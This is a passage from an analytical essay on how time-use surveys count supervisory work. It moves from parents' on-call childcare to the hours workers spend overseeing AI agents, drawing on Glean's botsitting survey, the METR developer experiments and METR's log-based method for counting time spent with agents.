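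The pandemic provided an external test of these measures. Suh and Folbre describe a Bureau comparison of May to December 2020 with the same months of 2019. Schools and nurseries were closed for much of the 2020 period. Active childcare fell, partly because parents drove their children to fewer activities, while "in your care" time rose by an hour a day. A survey that counted only activities would have recorded a drop in childcare even though children were at home more.

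### The United Nations definition

In March 2024 the United Nations Statistical Commission endorsed an international definition of supervisory care. UN Women defines it as on-call time in which a carer is not interacting with the other person but is close by and "readily available to offer direct care if needed". It can apply to adults who need help with daily routines as well as to children. According to a report to the UN Statistical Commission (2024), the experts who developed the definition drew on the American survey and on pilot studies by UN Women and the International Labour Organization.

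Unlike the American definition, the experts' definition of supervisory care includes the hours when the child is asleep. It also includes hours when the carer is resting or doing something else, even paid work. A country that followed it strictly would report far more supervisory care than the United States does, even if parents in both countries lived the same way.

Agreeing on a definition is easier than getting people to answer in line with it. A year before the endorsement, UN Women's *Enhancing the Accuracy of Gender Data* (2023) presented cognitive tests of Spanish wording that the agency ran with a centre for gender statistics in Mexico and the university El Colegio de México. People typically remembered on-call time only when an interviewer asked about it directly. Some did not see how it differed from active care, and some may have exaggerated for fear of being judged. The phrase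 they used most was "estar al pendiente", roughly "to be minding". The researchers recommend testing survey wording locally, because expressions vary even within a country.

Some people in the tests thought they were supervising a child if the child could reach them by phone. The researchers want survey questions to exclude this. A parent at the office can tell a child where the plasters are, but the definition requires a carer to be near enough to help in person, for example by putting one on.

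The tests also suggested that two parents may both count the same hour. Under Payne's rule for simultaneous work, only one of them should count it, but analysts cannot apply that rule to the American survey because it has only one parent's account. The overlap is probably large, since the average mother's and father's active and secondary childcare add up to almost 15 hours a day in Stewart and Allard's figures. That is about as long as children are likely to be awake, and many of these children spent part of the day at school.

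As Folbre suggests, a survey that collected diaries from everyone in the household could identify the hours when parents share supervision. The right way to count those hours would still depend on what the total is for. For pricing the work, an afternoon with both parents at home counts as one afternoon of supervision. In a study of what keeps parents from taking jobs, the same afternoon hardly counts for either of them, because each could have gone out as long as the other stayed.

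### A constraint or an activity

Folbre argues that on-call time matters because it limits what else a parent can do. A parent who has to stay near a child cannot take most jobs, so they may do the laundry or cook a more elaborate meal instead. This could explain why better appliances don't necessarily reduce housework, and why public childcare often makes little difference to the time parents spend on active care. Parents can bathe and feed their children before or after work, but they cannot be at home and at the office at the same time. In the Australian data from 1997, an eight-hour working day outside the home reduced a mother's active childcare by only 24 minutes. Most of the eight hours must have come from other activities, probably including supervision. In *The Temporal Demands of Parental Child Care*, a later version of Suh and Folbre's study, likely supervision takes 2.9 times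 as long as active care in American data from 2004 to 2019, and it is more closely associated with shorter hours of paid work.

Other researchers have been wary of counting a constraint alongside the things people do. Folbre cites the Norwegian researcher Dagfinn Aas, who insisted in 1982 that "concrete and observable behavior" must take priority when researchers classify time. There is also a risk of double counting. An extra hour of one main activity means an hour less of another, but Stewart and Allard point out that secondary childcare has no such limit because it happens during other activities. Adding their averages for main-activity and secondary childcare gives 7.6 hours a day, but the 5.8 secondary hours are already in the diary as cooking, television or something else. Publishing the two figures side by side without a total would avoid this problem and still show the constraint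 that Folbre wants surveys to record.

Researchers also disagree about whether surveys need a special question. Mullan and Craig argue that being near a child and being responsible for one are interchangeable measures, because parents stay near their children on purpose. American mothers in their sample had a child in their care for 10.3 hours a day, but were in the same room as one for only 8.4. In Australia, Britain and Italy, where a child in another room could also count as being "with" a parent, mothers were with a child for 12.4, 9.9 and 9.4 hours. Mullan and Craig consider these figures close enough to the American 10.3 to support their view. But the range is wide, and similar averages in different countries don't show that parents in any one country would report the same hours to both questions.

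In *A new model of parental time investments*, Cuevas-Ruiz, Gimenez-Nadal and colleagues (2025) use a child's presence to measure parents' on-call time throughout childhood. Using American Time Use Survey data from 2003 to 2022, they counted a parent as on call whenever a child was in the same room or out with them, unless childcare was the main activity. The survey doesn't follow the same people over time, so the researchers used childless people as stand-ins for the parents before they had children. These people were of the same sex as the parents, had similar education and marital status, were a few years younger, and had taken part in the survey the same number of years earlier.

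Mothers' active childcare fell from about 25 hours a week after the first birth to 5 when the child was 17, while their on-call time stayed at roughly 30 to 35 hours. Over the same years, mothers lost an average of 14 hours of paid work a week relative to fathers. To explain this loss, Cuevas-Ruiz and colleagues divided the extra hours of care that mothers provided, relative to fathers, by the paid hours they lost. In the year of the birth, the extra active childcare equalled 79 percent of the lost hours and the extra on-call time 67 percent. When the child was 16, active childcare equalled 37 percent and on-call time 56 percent. They conclude that active childcare explains most of the early loss of paid work and that on-call care explains why so much of it persists.

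"Explains" is too strong a word here. The two percentages for the year of the birth add up to 146, so they can't be shares of a whole. The cause could also run in the other direction, since a mother who leaves her job because her employer won't let her work part-time will be in the same room as her child more often. The measure is weakest for teenagers, since a parent watching television with a 16-year-old is probably not supervising anyone. The researchers checked their measure against the "in your care" answers and found that over 90 percent of the time with a child present was also time in the parent's care. But interviewers ask that question only about children under 13, so the check doesn't cover the teenage years, when on-call time makes up nearly all of the care the researchers count.

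### A question for someone overseeing an AI agent

A survey of AI oversight could follow the American order, with the diary first and the question about supervision afterwards. For the insurance clerk whose agent matches invoices from nine until noon, the question might be:

> "Yesterday an AI agent was working on a task for you from 9:00 to 12:00. During which of the activities you told me about could you have stepped in within two minutes if needed?"

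The clerk might pick the letters and the coffee break but leave out a 40-minute meeting. The start and end times could come from the agent's activity log, which should be more reliable than a parent's memory of bedtime. The wording is an illustration and would need its own cognitive tests. "Responsible for" would probably be too broad here as well, since a clerk may have to answer for what an agent did while the clerk slept.

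The two-minute limit replaces the requirement that a parent be nearby. Supervising an AI system from a distance is normal, and a clerk in the canteen may be able to stop the agent from a phone, so the United Nations' rule against counting phone contact would exclude real oversight. How quickly the person has to respond matters more than where they are. With a limit of two minutes the meeting doesn't count, but with a limit of an hour it does, and so might an evening at home. The designers would have to choose a limit to suit the task, perhaps based on how much damage the agent could do before someone stopped it. They could also ask what the agent kept the clerk from doing, which is closer to Folbre's idea of a constraint. The answer would depend on the time allowed to respond, since a person can go shopping if they have an hour but can hardly write a letter if they have ten seconds.

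Being able to step in also doesn't help much if the clerk doesn't know that anything is wrong. The American definition requires a parent to have a general idea of what the child is doing, which a parent at home can usually get by listening. An agent that has started matching invoices to the wrong claims may look, from across the room, the same as one that is working properly. A survey would therefore need a second question about how the clerk would have found out about a problem.

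One person may also oversee many systems at once. In the American survey, an hour with three children in a parent's care counts as one hour. By the same rule, a clerk with four agents running from nine until noon would have spent three hours on call, although the agents would have run for a total of twelve hours. This is the right way to count the clerk's time, but it doesn't show how many agents shared the clerk's attention. With forty agents running, the clerk could truthfully report being able to reach any one of them within two minutes, and still be unable to help two that failed at the same moment. The interviewer should therefore also ask for the largest number of agents running at once.

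Several people may also share one system, which causes the same double counting as with two parents. If three clerks each report being on call for the same agent for the same three hours, the survey would record nine hours, even if one clerk would have been enough. An employer could correct this more easily than a household survey can, by asking everyone on the shift which agent they were watching.

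## Asking workers: national time diaries and the "botsitting" survey

Office workers spend an average of 6.4 hours a week "botsitting", according to Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), a press release from a company that sells AI software to businesses. Botsitting is Glean's term for the labour of making AI usable, and no official survey is known to cover AI oversight as directly. National time diaries have sounder methods, but they record a day at work as more or less a single activity. Researchers have still used them to test whether people in jobs exposed to AI work longer days.

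### Longer workdays in jobs exposed to AI

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, analysed American Time Use Survey diaries from 2004 to 2023. Their main sample has about 124,000 people aged 16 to 65 and excludes the technology industry, because they wanted to study people who use AI and not people who invent it. Each person described a single day, so the researchers multiplied that day's hours by seven to get a weekly figure.

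The diaries contain nothing about AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated how exposed each occupation was to it. They picked about 9,000 highly cited AI patents and had one of OpenAI's GPT models score, from 1 to 10, how closely each patent matched the tasks in each occupation's official description. An occupation's exposure in a given year is the sum of its scores for patents from the latest five years. They then ranked the occupations from 1 to 100. In 2023, computer systems managers and management analysts were near the top, and barbers, dancers and meat packers were near the bottom. To study the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they used an existing measure of which tasks people could do better with a chatbot.

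The table shows how much longer people worked in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up.

| Comparison | Extra work a week |
|---|---|
| Different occupations, 2004–2023 | 2.25 hours |
| The same occupations as their exposure changed, 2004–2023 | 1.15 hours |
| The same occupations before and after ChatGPT, 2022–2023 | 3.75 hours |

The first figure allows for differences in age, education and industry, but management analysts may always have worked longer than barbers for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing each occupation with itself over time removes such lasting differences and roughly halves the estimated effect. The ChatGPT comparison gives the largest figure, more than a tenth of the 35.2 hours worked by the average person in the sample. Leisure fell by about the same amount.

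Jiang and colleagues think that AI makes an hour of work more productive, so employers want more hours and workers supply them. Several of their results fit this explanation. Hours rose more steeply with exposure, and wages were higher, in occupations where AI mostly helps people than in those where it mostly replaces them. The ChatGPT effect was stronger in states where more people searched for ChatGPT on Google. They found no link between exposure and the number of jobs, which counts against the idea that people were working longer to cover for colleagues who had lost their jobs.

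The ChatGPT result is probably too large to be the effect of ChatGPT alone. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 33 percent of organisations were using generative AI in 2023. If a third of workers in the more exposed occupation used ChatGPT, nobody in the less exposed occupation did, and only users' hours changed, each user would have had to work about 11 extra hours a week to produce the result. The comparison also picks up anything else that changed between the two years. Many employers were still revising their rules on working from home in 2023, and those rules mattered most for office jobs, which are also heavily exposed to generative AI. The researchers control for changes in each state and industry, but not for changes that affected some occupations more than others. In all three comparisons, exposure is only a guess about who used AI, since respondents did not have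 to report whether they used it.

Even if AI did lengthen the working week by an hour or so, the diaries can't show what people did with the hour. An insurance clerk might have spent it correcting AI drafts or writing more letters. Jiang and colleagues measured work by adding up the American survey's codes for it. One is "work, main job", and the others cover things like eating or exercising as part of the job, security procedures and waiting. These codes don't distinguish writing a contract from checking one. The data also end in 2023, when most people used generative AI by typing questions into a chatbot and few had agents to oversee.

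### Why diaries treat paid work as one block

Statistical offices could ask for more detail about work, but they tell people not to give it. In *Looking into the Black Box of Employment*, Bittman (2016) examines the sample page that shows people how to fill in a paper diary. On the Australian page, the person at work has written "working" as the main activity and "nothing" for what else they were doing. The European page is almost the same.

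As with childcare, people are more likely to report an activity when the form gives it as an example. If the form's examples are "working" and "nothing", a clerk is unlikely to add "keeping an eye on the agent".

Bittman traces the lack of detail partly to resistance to scientific management. In the early twentieth century, followers of the engineer F. W. Taylor timed factory workers, broke skilled jobs into small routine steps and moved control of the work to a planning department. Workers hated this, and so did foremen, because the planners were taking over their role. After a strike at the Watertown Arsenal in 1911, a committee of Congress prohibited these methods in government establishments, and the House of Representatives later banned stopwatches in factories. Bittman suggests that statistical offices may have thought it unwise to ask workers for anything that looked like a time-and-motion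 study.

This is a conjecture, and Bittman also gives a simpler reason. A morning's work can include dozens of short tasks that interrupt one another, and someone who already has to account for 24 hours may give up if asked to list every task. People may also dislike reporting the non-work things they do at work.

That fear would matter in a survey of AI oversight, because a clerk who truthfully reported approving forty AI drafts in ten minutes would be recording their own carelessness. Bittman's solution is to collect very little from each person. A phone app notifies people three times a day for two or three weeks, and each time they report only what they did in the previous hour, in six-minute blocks. Most people need less than 90 seconds to answer. Two working weeks would yield 30 hours from each clerk, which is too few to judge that clerk fairly, but 200 clerks would supply 6,000 hours,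 enough to describe the occupation. In a pilot with university staff, the app could distinguish marking from lectures, and even main from secondary supervision of a doctoral student.

### A diary of the working day

Britain's Office for National Statistics has shown that a statistical office can collect this kind of detail too. In February 2024 it ran a pilot diary for public-sector workers to help measure the productivity of public services. About 1,900 people filled in 3,005 online diaries of sufficient quality. They entered their main activity in ten-minute periods and up to five secondary activities in five-minute periods, choosing from codes for particular tasks. For example, the average time spent on a task as a main activity, among people who did it, was 4 hours and 46 minutes a day for teaching or assisting in a classroom and 2 hours and 42 minutes for managing records.

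None of the published codes mentions AI, but some describe the kind of work oversight involves. Records management includes "reading, reviewing, or editing documentation or paperwork", and project management includes reviewing reports. In a diary like this, the insurance clerk could have entered the letters as the main activity and the agent as a secondary one. But the clerk might not have thought to include the agent, since few parents mention supervision unless asked.

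The pilot's averages are less useful than its method. Participants chose any two working days out of eight, so they could avoid the busiest ones. The office invited people who had agreed to further research after an earlier survey, along with volunteers who came through their employers, and 40 percent took part. It did not adjust the results for people's working patterns, so adding up the daily averages does not give a weekly total. About 85 percent of workers rated themselves at least 80 percent productive on the day, which may reflect how people describe their work to a government survey.

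### What the 6.4 hours include

Glean's figure comes from a survey of 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer. Half were in the United States, a quarter in Britain and a quarter in Australia. They answered between December 2025 and January 2026. The full report, *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), divides the average week of botsitting as follows.

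| Activity | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Debugging | 1.7 |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |
| Total | 6.4 |

Only the second and third rows, which total 3.9 hours, are clearly active oversight. Giving context means telling the AI which file is the latest or what an abbreviation stands for. That is part of instructing it, so it counts as oversight in the wider sense, but people have to brief a new colleague in the same way. Switching between tools is not oversight, but it can account for only a few minutes of the total.

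Botsitting is also hard to separate from ordinary use of AI. Hinds and colleagues class generating a draft as using AI, and rewriting the prompt to get a better draft as botsitting. Someone who gets a good draft on the fourth attempt may not know how much of that time was botsitting.

The list does not include on-call time. But in *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken*, Newport describes an interview in which Hinds said that workers overlook some of the time they spend waiting for agents to finish. Newport adds that some people now call this waiting "botsitting", so the word has at least two meanings. For the clerk whose agent runs from nine until noon, botsitting in the report's sense would take about 25 minutes of active oversight plus any time spent on instructions, while in Newport's sense it could take most of the three hours.

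The report's methods section describes the sample and the checks for careless answers, but not the wording of the question behind the 6.4 hours. The results suggest that people divided their total time with AI into categories. Botsitting took 37 percent of it, producing work took 36 percent, and learning about the tools and building agents took 27 percent. If 6.4 hours is 37 percent, the average worker spent about 17 hours a week with AI. Any error in that total would carry over to the botsitting estimate. If the true total were 12 hours, the same 37 percent would be 4.4 hours.

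Glean has an interest in the result because it sells software that gives AI tools access to a company's own information. In its press release, Glean blames a lack of context for using up the time that AI saves, and giving the AI context is the largest item in the table. The report's authors include academics from Stanford, Berkeley and other universities. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember their time or answer in ways that make them look good, and that the sample has a larger share of AI users, senior staff and technology workers than the working population. They report that their main findings hold after adjusting for such differences, but the 6.4 hours still describe people who work mainly on computers, not the whole workforce.

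The survey gives some reason to doubt that all this time is wasted. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40 percent of their AI time botsitting, compared with 33 percent for people who got less out of it. Glean accepts in *The hidden work of making AI usable* that verification is part of responsible AI use. The survey also suggests that many people check too little. Among AI users, 41 percent said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain, and 12 percent said they knowingly pass on output they believe is wrong. A low figure for oversight time could therefore mean that the AI needs little checking or that nobody is checking it.

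Workers were 40 percent more likely to say that AI wore them out for each additional 10 percent of their AI time spent debugging. The link with exhaustion was much weaker for time spent supervising output. These are only associations, and a worker who is already tired may take longer to debug. Still, they are a reason for surveys to ask how demanding the time was, because two people who both report four hours of oversight may differ greatly in how tired it left them.

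### Repairing a colleague's AI output

When people skip the checking, someone else may have to do it later. Hinds and colleagues borrow the term "workslop" from researchers at Stanford and the company BetterUp, who use it for AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. In 2025 those researchers asked workers how much time they spent dealing with workslop, and valued that time at the workers' own pay.

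This approach includes people whom a survey of AI users could miss. If a salesperson sends out a careless AI-written report and a manager spends two hours correcting it, the salesperson saves time and the manager does all the oversight, perhaps without using AI. Glean's survey has a category for cleaning up, but cleaning up and switching tools together come to only 12 minutes a week. Either such repairs are rare or people don't think of them as time spent with AI.

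Pricing the repair at the manager's own pay is a form of opportunity-cost valuation, so the same repair costs more when a better-paid person does it, as with the lawyer who cleaned the flat. An organisation could therefore appear to have a worse workslop problem only because its bad reports go to senior people. This method suits some purposes, since a manager's two hours may be worth more, but it makes the total a poor measure of how much faulty work the AI tools produce.

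### Errors in remembered hours

Glean's survey, like most surveys of AI at work, relies on stylised questions. A clerk who is asked how many hours a week they spend checking AI output has to decide what counts as checking, remember each occasion, estimate how long it took, add up the times and judge whether the week was typical. A mistake at any step affects the answer.

Bittman cites several comparisons from the early 1990s as evidence that people's estimates of even their weekly working hours are unreliable, whereas diaries generally capture when work starts and stops. In the American data that Jiang and colleagues used, 37.5 percent of people said they usually worked exactly 40 hours. Many presumably had 40-hour contracts, but some were probably rounding. Time spent checking AI output should be harder to recall than the length of a working week, because checking happens in short bursts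 and has no fixed start or end.

It is hard to know whether people would overestimate or underestimate the time they spend overseeing AI. An afternoon spent fixing a broken spreadsheet is easier to remember than fifty quick glances at correct answers, so people may overstate the repairs and understate the routine checks. They can also be wrong about whether AI saves them time at all. In one experiment, software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

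Government data cast doubt on the 11 hours a week that workers in Glean's survey said AI saved them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports on a national survey from March 2026. People who had used AI at work in the past week said how many more hours they would have needed without it.

| Extra hours needed without AI | Share of users |
|---|---|
| More than four | 15% |
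| Three to four | 15% |
| One to two | 31% |
| Less than one | 25% |
| None | 10% |
| AI added time | 3% |

If the answers refer to a week and we take the middle of each range, everyone below the top group together adds only about 1.1 hours to the average. For the average to reach 11, people in the top group would need to have saved about 66 hours each. Even if they saved 20 hours each, the average would be only about four. Glean surveyed only full-time computer workers, who probably save more than most, but that hardly explains such a wide gap. People who overstate how much time AI saves them may also misjudge how much time they spend overseeing it.

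### What national surveys ask about AI

The Census Bureau's question covers oversight only indirectly, through its effect on the hours saved. Someone who spent six hours checking AI drafts that would have taken nine hours to write should answer "three", and so should someone who saved three hours and checked nothing.

Other large surveys ask about time spent with AI without separating out the time spent checking its work. WFH Research's *Questions and Responses SWAA July 2026* (2026), the questionnaire for a survey of up to 8,000 working-age Americans, asks how long people spent "actively using" generative AI on the days they used it for their job, with five possible answers from less than 15 minutes to more than four hours a day. The insurance clerk could count only the 25 minutes of active oversight and choose "between 15 minutes and 1 hour", or count the whole time the agent ran and choose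 "between 2 and 4 hours". The word "actively" suggests the first answer, but a clerk who printed out the agent's work and read it at lunch might not count that as using AI. The questionnaire also asks how often people think they can trust information from AI, but not how long they spend checking it.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey that reaches about 5,000 Americans at a time. The survey shows each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to an official database, and asks which they do and which they regularly use generative AI for. It does not ask how long they spend checking the results, but it could do so with one more question about each task they select.

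Asking task by task would probably work better than adding "checking AI output" to the list. When researchers classified ChatGPT conversations using the same official list of tasks, more than 15 percent fell under editing written material, but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which the database lists editing as a task. Bick and colleagues explain that most people edit as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. Checking is probably similar, since an accountant who corrects an AI-written summary would say they were preparing the accounts.

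Surveys need to ask about time directly, because how much people edit an AI's output doesn't show how long they spent checking it. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that workers kept about two-thirds of outputs with at most minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid 5 percent. How much they edited was not consistently related to how much time they said they saved. That makes sense if much of the work is reading. A lawyer may spend an hour reading a contract and change one word, and another may leave it unchanged without reading it.

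Official surveys may soon ask more about AI. In the spring of 2026, nine American senators urged federal statistical agencies to collect better data on AI's effects on workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes questions in response, including an annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. The supplement would ask how long people use AI on a typical day and how many more hours they would need without it, but it has no question about checking AI's work. If the agencies adopt these questions unchanged, the United States will have regular figures on the time AI saves but not on the time people spend overseeing it.

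### Gross and net oversight

Even with a good question about checking, the answers would be hard to interpret, because people checked each other's work before AI. Gross oversight is all the time people spend overseeing an AI system. Net oversight is the part of that time they would not have spent on oversight if people had done the same work.

Suppose an AI system writes ten claim summaries a day and a team leader takes nine minutes to check each one. Gross oversight is 90 minutes. When staff wrote the summaries, the team leader took six minutes to check each one, or an hour for ten, so net oversight is 30 minutes. If staff also used to spend two minutes rereading each summary before handing it in, another 20 minutes of checking is saved, and net oversight falls to 10 minutes. Net oversight could be negative if the AI made fewer mistakes than the staff and the team leader learned to check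 less.

A simple comparison of diaries from before and after the AI system arrived might give a different answer. If staff used to write only five summaries a day and the team leader spent 30 minutes checking them, the current 90 minutes of checking is an increase of an hour. Half of that increase comes from the firm producing twice as many summaries. To measure net oversight, a survey therefore has to record the amount of work as well as the time.

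A firm that wants to know how many people to put on duty needs the gross figure, because someone has to do all 90 minutes of checking. A firm deciding whether the AI system is worth having needs to compare the net figure with the time staff no longer spend writing. Hinds and Leonardi (2026), in *How Much Time Do Your Employees Spend Botsitting?*, urge managers to account for the hidden labour of human oversight, but a manager who attributed all 90 minutes to the AI system would make it look worse than it is.

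Glean's comparison of 6.4 hours of botsitting with 11 hours saved has a related problem. The company writes that more than half of the saved time "comes back in another form", which implies that readers should subtract one number from the other, but whether they should depends on what the 11 hours mean. If people were comparing a whole week with AI to a whole week without it, they had already allowed for botsitting, and subtracting it would count it twice. If they meant the hours of work that AI now does for them, subtracting makes more sense. The second reading fits the survey's finding that AI automates 27 percent of people's work, since 27 percent of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. Even on that reading, part of the 6.4 hours would be checking and briefing that people would have done for a colleague anyway.

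Diaries with task codes, like those in the British pilot, could provide the baseline for net oversight by recording how long people spent reviewing documents before AI wrote any of them. This baseline is easiest to collect before an organisation adopts an AI system. Afterwards, researchers would have to find a similar team without one, or ask people to remember how long they used to spend checking each other's work.

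## Watching and logging software developers who use AI agents

An experiment can supply a baseline of work done without AI, which is hard to collect once everyone uses AI. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly decided whether software developers could use AI on each task, and had them record their screens as they worked. In a similar METR experiment later that year, some developers left agents running while they did something else, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR has also tried to estimate people's time from the messages they type to their agents.

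### Screen recordings from early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment, in which sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed the tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and versions of Anthropic's Claude that are long out of date.

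Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20 percent.

The developers misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe for a single task. Errors in their reported hours do not explain the mistake. When Becker and colleagues repeated the calculation using the length of the screen recordings, the slowdown was 25 percent, compared with 24 percent using the reported hours for the same tasks. A survey is therefore more reliable when it asks how long people spent checking AI output than when it asks how much time AI saved them, at least if it asks soon afterwards, as METR did.

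Answers about a longer period are less reliable. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who also had to divide their working time between activities. By far the most common fault METR flagged was shares that added up to 150 percent or more, even at the low end of every range. Stylised questions about housework have the same weakness.

To find out how the developers in the 2025 trial spent their time, METR hired people who could program to watch 143 hours of the recordings and label what was happening, to within about ten seconds. The 27 labels included writing a prompt, waiting for the AI, reading its output and cleaning up its code. The researchers then dropped recordings with technical faults, tasks on which developers had used AI against the rules, and recordings whose length differed by more than 20 percent from the time the developer had reported, which left 84 hours.

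When developers could use AI, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4 percent waiting for it. On an average two-hour task, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 minutes of waiting. In the recordings, they also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a somewhat larger share with nothing happening on the screen.

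The result is close to a time diary of AI oversight, but filled in by someone other than the developer. It has some of the weaknesses of a diary with no column for secondary activities. Labellers gave each stretch of video a single label, for the developer's main activity. One developer told the researchers about using Twitter while the AI worked. A labeller could mark that as waiting or as unrelated to work, but not both, so the AI was probably running for more than 4 percent of the time.

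The 9 percent is probably also too low as a measure of checking. Thinking had its own label, and so did running tests, whether a person or the AI had written the code. Ten minutes spent testing the AI's code therefore didn't count as time reviewing it. The figure could also be too high or too low because the labellers began with the shortest recordings, so that they could finish more of them, and because many developers didn't record the small changes they made after a colleague had reviewed their work.

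The office workers in Glean's survey reported spending about 23 percent of their time with AI on supervising its output and debugging. METR's percentage is a share of a larger total, which includes the time developers spent coding by hand. The gap may also arise because METR observed people and Glean surveyed them. Three-quarters of METR's developers said they read every line of AI code that they used, which is hard to reconcile with 11 minutes in a two-hour task unless they used little of it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions.

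This kind of observation would be hard to extend to a whole occupation. Labelling was so slow that the researchers covered only 29 percent of the hours worked. METR also paid the developers $150 an hour to take part. An employer who asked ordinary staff to record their screens all day would run into the resistance that Bittman describes in the history of time-and-motion studies.

### When tasks overlap

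METR began its second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many of them were using agents such as Claude Code, which can work on a task for minutes or hours without help. In its February update, METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18 percent for the original developers (uncertainty range: 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer) and by 4 percent for the new ones (15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

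METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the experiment missed the people and tasks that gained most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

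Some developers also said it was hard to report how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. METR considers this problem less serious than the missing tasks, but it matters more for measuring oversight.

Suppose a developer spends two minutes giving an agent a task at 10:00, works on something else until 10:45, and then checks the agent's code for ten minutes. The task took 55 minutes from start to finish, but only 12 minutes of the developer's time. If it would have taken an hour by hand, AI cut the elapsed time by 8 percent and the developer's working time by 80 percent. Elapsed time is useful for measuring how soon the code was ready, and working time for measuring how much labour it took. A developer asked only for the "time spent" could answer 55 minutes, 12 minutes, or something in between if they looked in on the agent a few times.

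A diary would settle this by counting each minute of the hour once. For the 43 minutes in the middle, it would list the other work as the main activity and the agent as the secondary one, as a household diary might list cooking and childcare. METR seems to be considering something similar, since it hopes to explore carefully worded survey questions "along with time-use studies", though it gives no design for the studies. Its other ideas include shorter and better-paid experiments, and experiments in which everyone does the same tasks.

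### Counting ten-minute windows

An activity log avoids the problem of memory. METR collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. To estimate how long each person spent working with AI, it divided the day into windows of ten minutes and counted every window in which the person had typed at least one message:

time with AI = 10 minutes × number of windows containing a typed message.

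If someone writes to three agents in the same time window, that window counts only once, so their measured time can't exceed 24 hours a day, however many agents they run.

The rule makes two kinds of error, and both appear in this invented morning:

| Time | What the developer does | Actual oversight | Time counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:10 | Types a prompt for one minute, then answers email | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
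| 9:30–9:40 | The same | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| 10:00–10:10 | The same | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| 10:20–11:00 | Reads the agent's code without typing | 40 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Total | | 43 minutes | 30 minutes |

Three one-minute prompts count as half an hour, and 40 minutes of silent reading count as nothing. These errors happen to partly cancel in the total. The estimate will be too high for a developer who sends many short messages and reads little, and far too low for one who sends a single message and then studies the result.

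Changing the length of the window does not help much. With one-minute windows, the three prompts would correctly count as three minutes, but the reading would still not count. The rule would also miss reading that is now counted because it happens within a few minutes of a message. To record reading, the software would have to log something else, such as scrolling or which file is open, and even that would not show whether anyone was looking at the screen.

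METR designed the rule to estimate how much time AI saves, not to measure oversight. A language model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the same work without AI. Dividing that estimate by the human time counted gave savings factors of about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people. METR treats these as rough upper limits on the real productivity gain, partly because people use AI for jobs that suit it and for jobs they would not otherwise have done. Unrecorded reading also makes the savings look larger, because it lowers the count of human time.

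The most extreme case METR describes had a savings factor of 196. Someone sent an agent two messages asking it to evaluate 23 software tools, and the language model estimated that the job would have taken 785 minutes by hand. The method therefore counted only about four minutes of human time (785 divided by 196). Reading the evaluation carefully would probably have taken longer than that.

The figure could be as low as four minutes because METR used a different rule to calculate the time for a single transcript. If a person wrote to *n* agents in the same ten-minute window, METR assigned each agent 10/*n* minutes. An agent that received two messages, each in a window when the person wrote to five agents, would get two minutes per message, or four in total.

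When agents overlap, then, there are at least three quantities to choose from. Take a window in which a developer writes to four agents, all of which run for the full ten minutes:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| The developer's time | 10 minutes |
| The developer's time for each agent, split equally | 2.5 minutes |
| The agents' total running time | 40 minutes |

The first figure is the right one for counting labour, as with the clerk whose four agents ran all morning. The second would help an employer charge the cost of oversight to different projects, although an equal split is a guess, since one agent may have needed nine of the ten minutes and the other three only a glance each. Dividing the third by the first shows how thinly the developer's attention was spread, though the third is not itself a measure of human time.

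None of the three includes an agent the developer did not write to. If a fifth agent had been running on a long task while the developer stood ready to help it, METR's rules would have assigned it no time. On-call time therefore counts only when the person is typing to another agent. The total for a day falls between active oversight and staffed hours, depending on how often the person writes to agents.

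One of the seven, whom METR calls Technical Staff A, averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. A writes detailed plans so that agents can sometimes run alone for one to three hours or more, starts new sessions in the meantime, and often has more than ten windows open to monitor them. METR puts A's time with Claude Code at 11.3 hours a day over 26 days, compared with 1.3 to 4.1 hours a day for the others. A therefore accounts for nearly half of the roughly 600 hours in the data.

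If those hours come from the window rule, A must have typed a message in about 68 different windows on an average day. At a minute each, 68 messages would take little more than an hour. From the log alone, it would be hard to tell 11 hours of steady concentration from 11 hours of checking in every ten minutes, though A may well have worked exceptionally long days. A's average of 2.3 agents also does not show the busiest moments, when many more may have been running.

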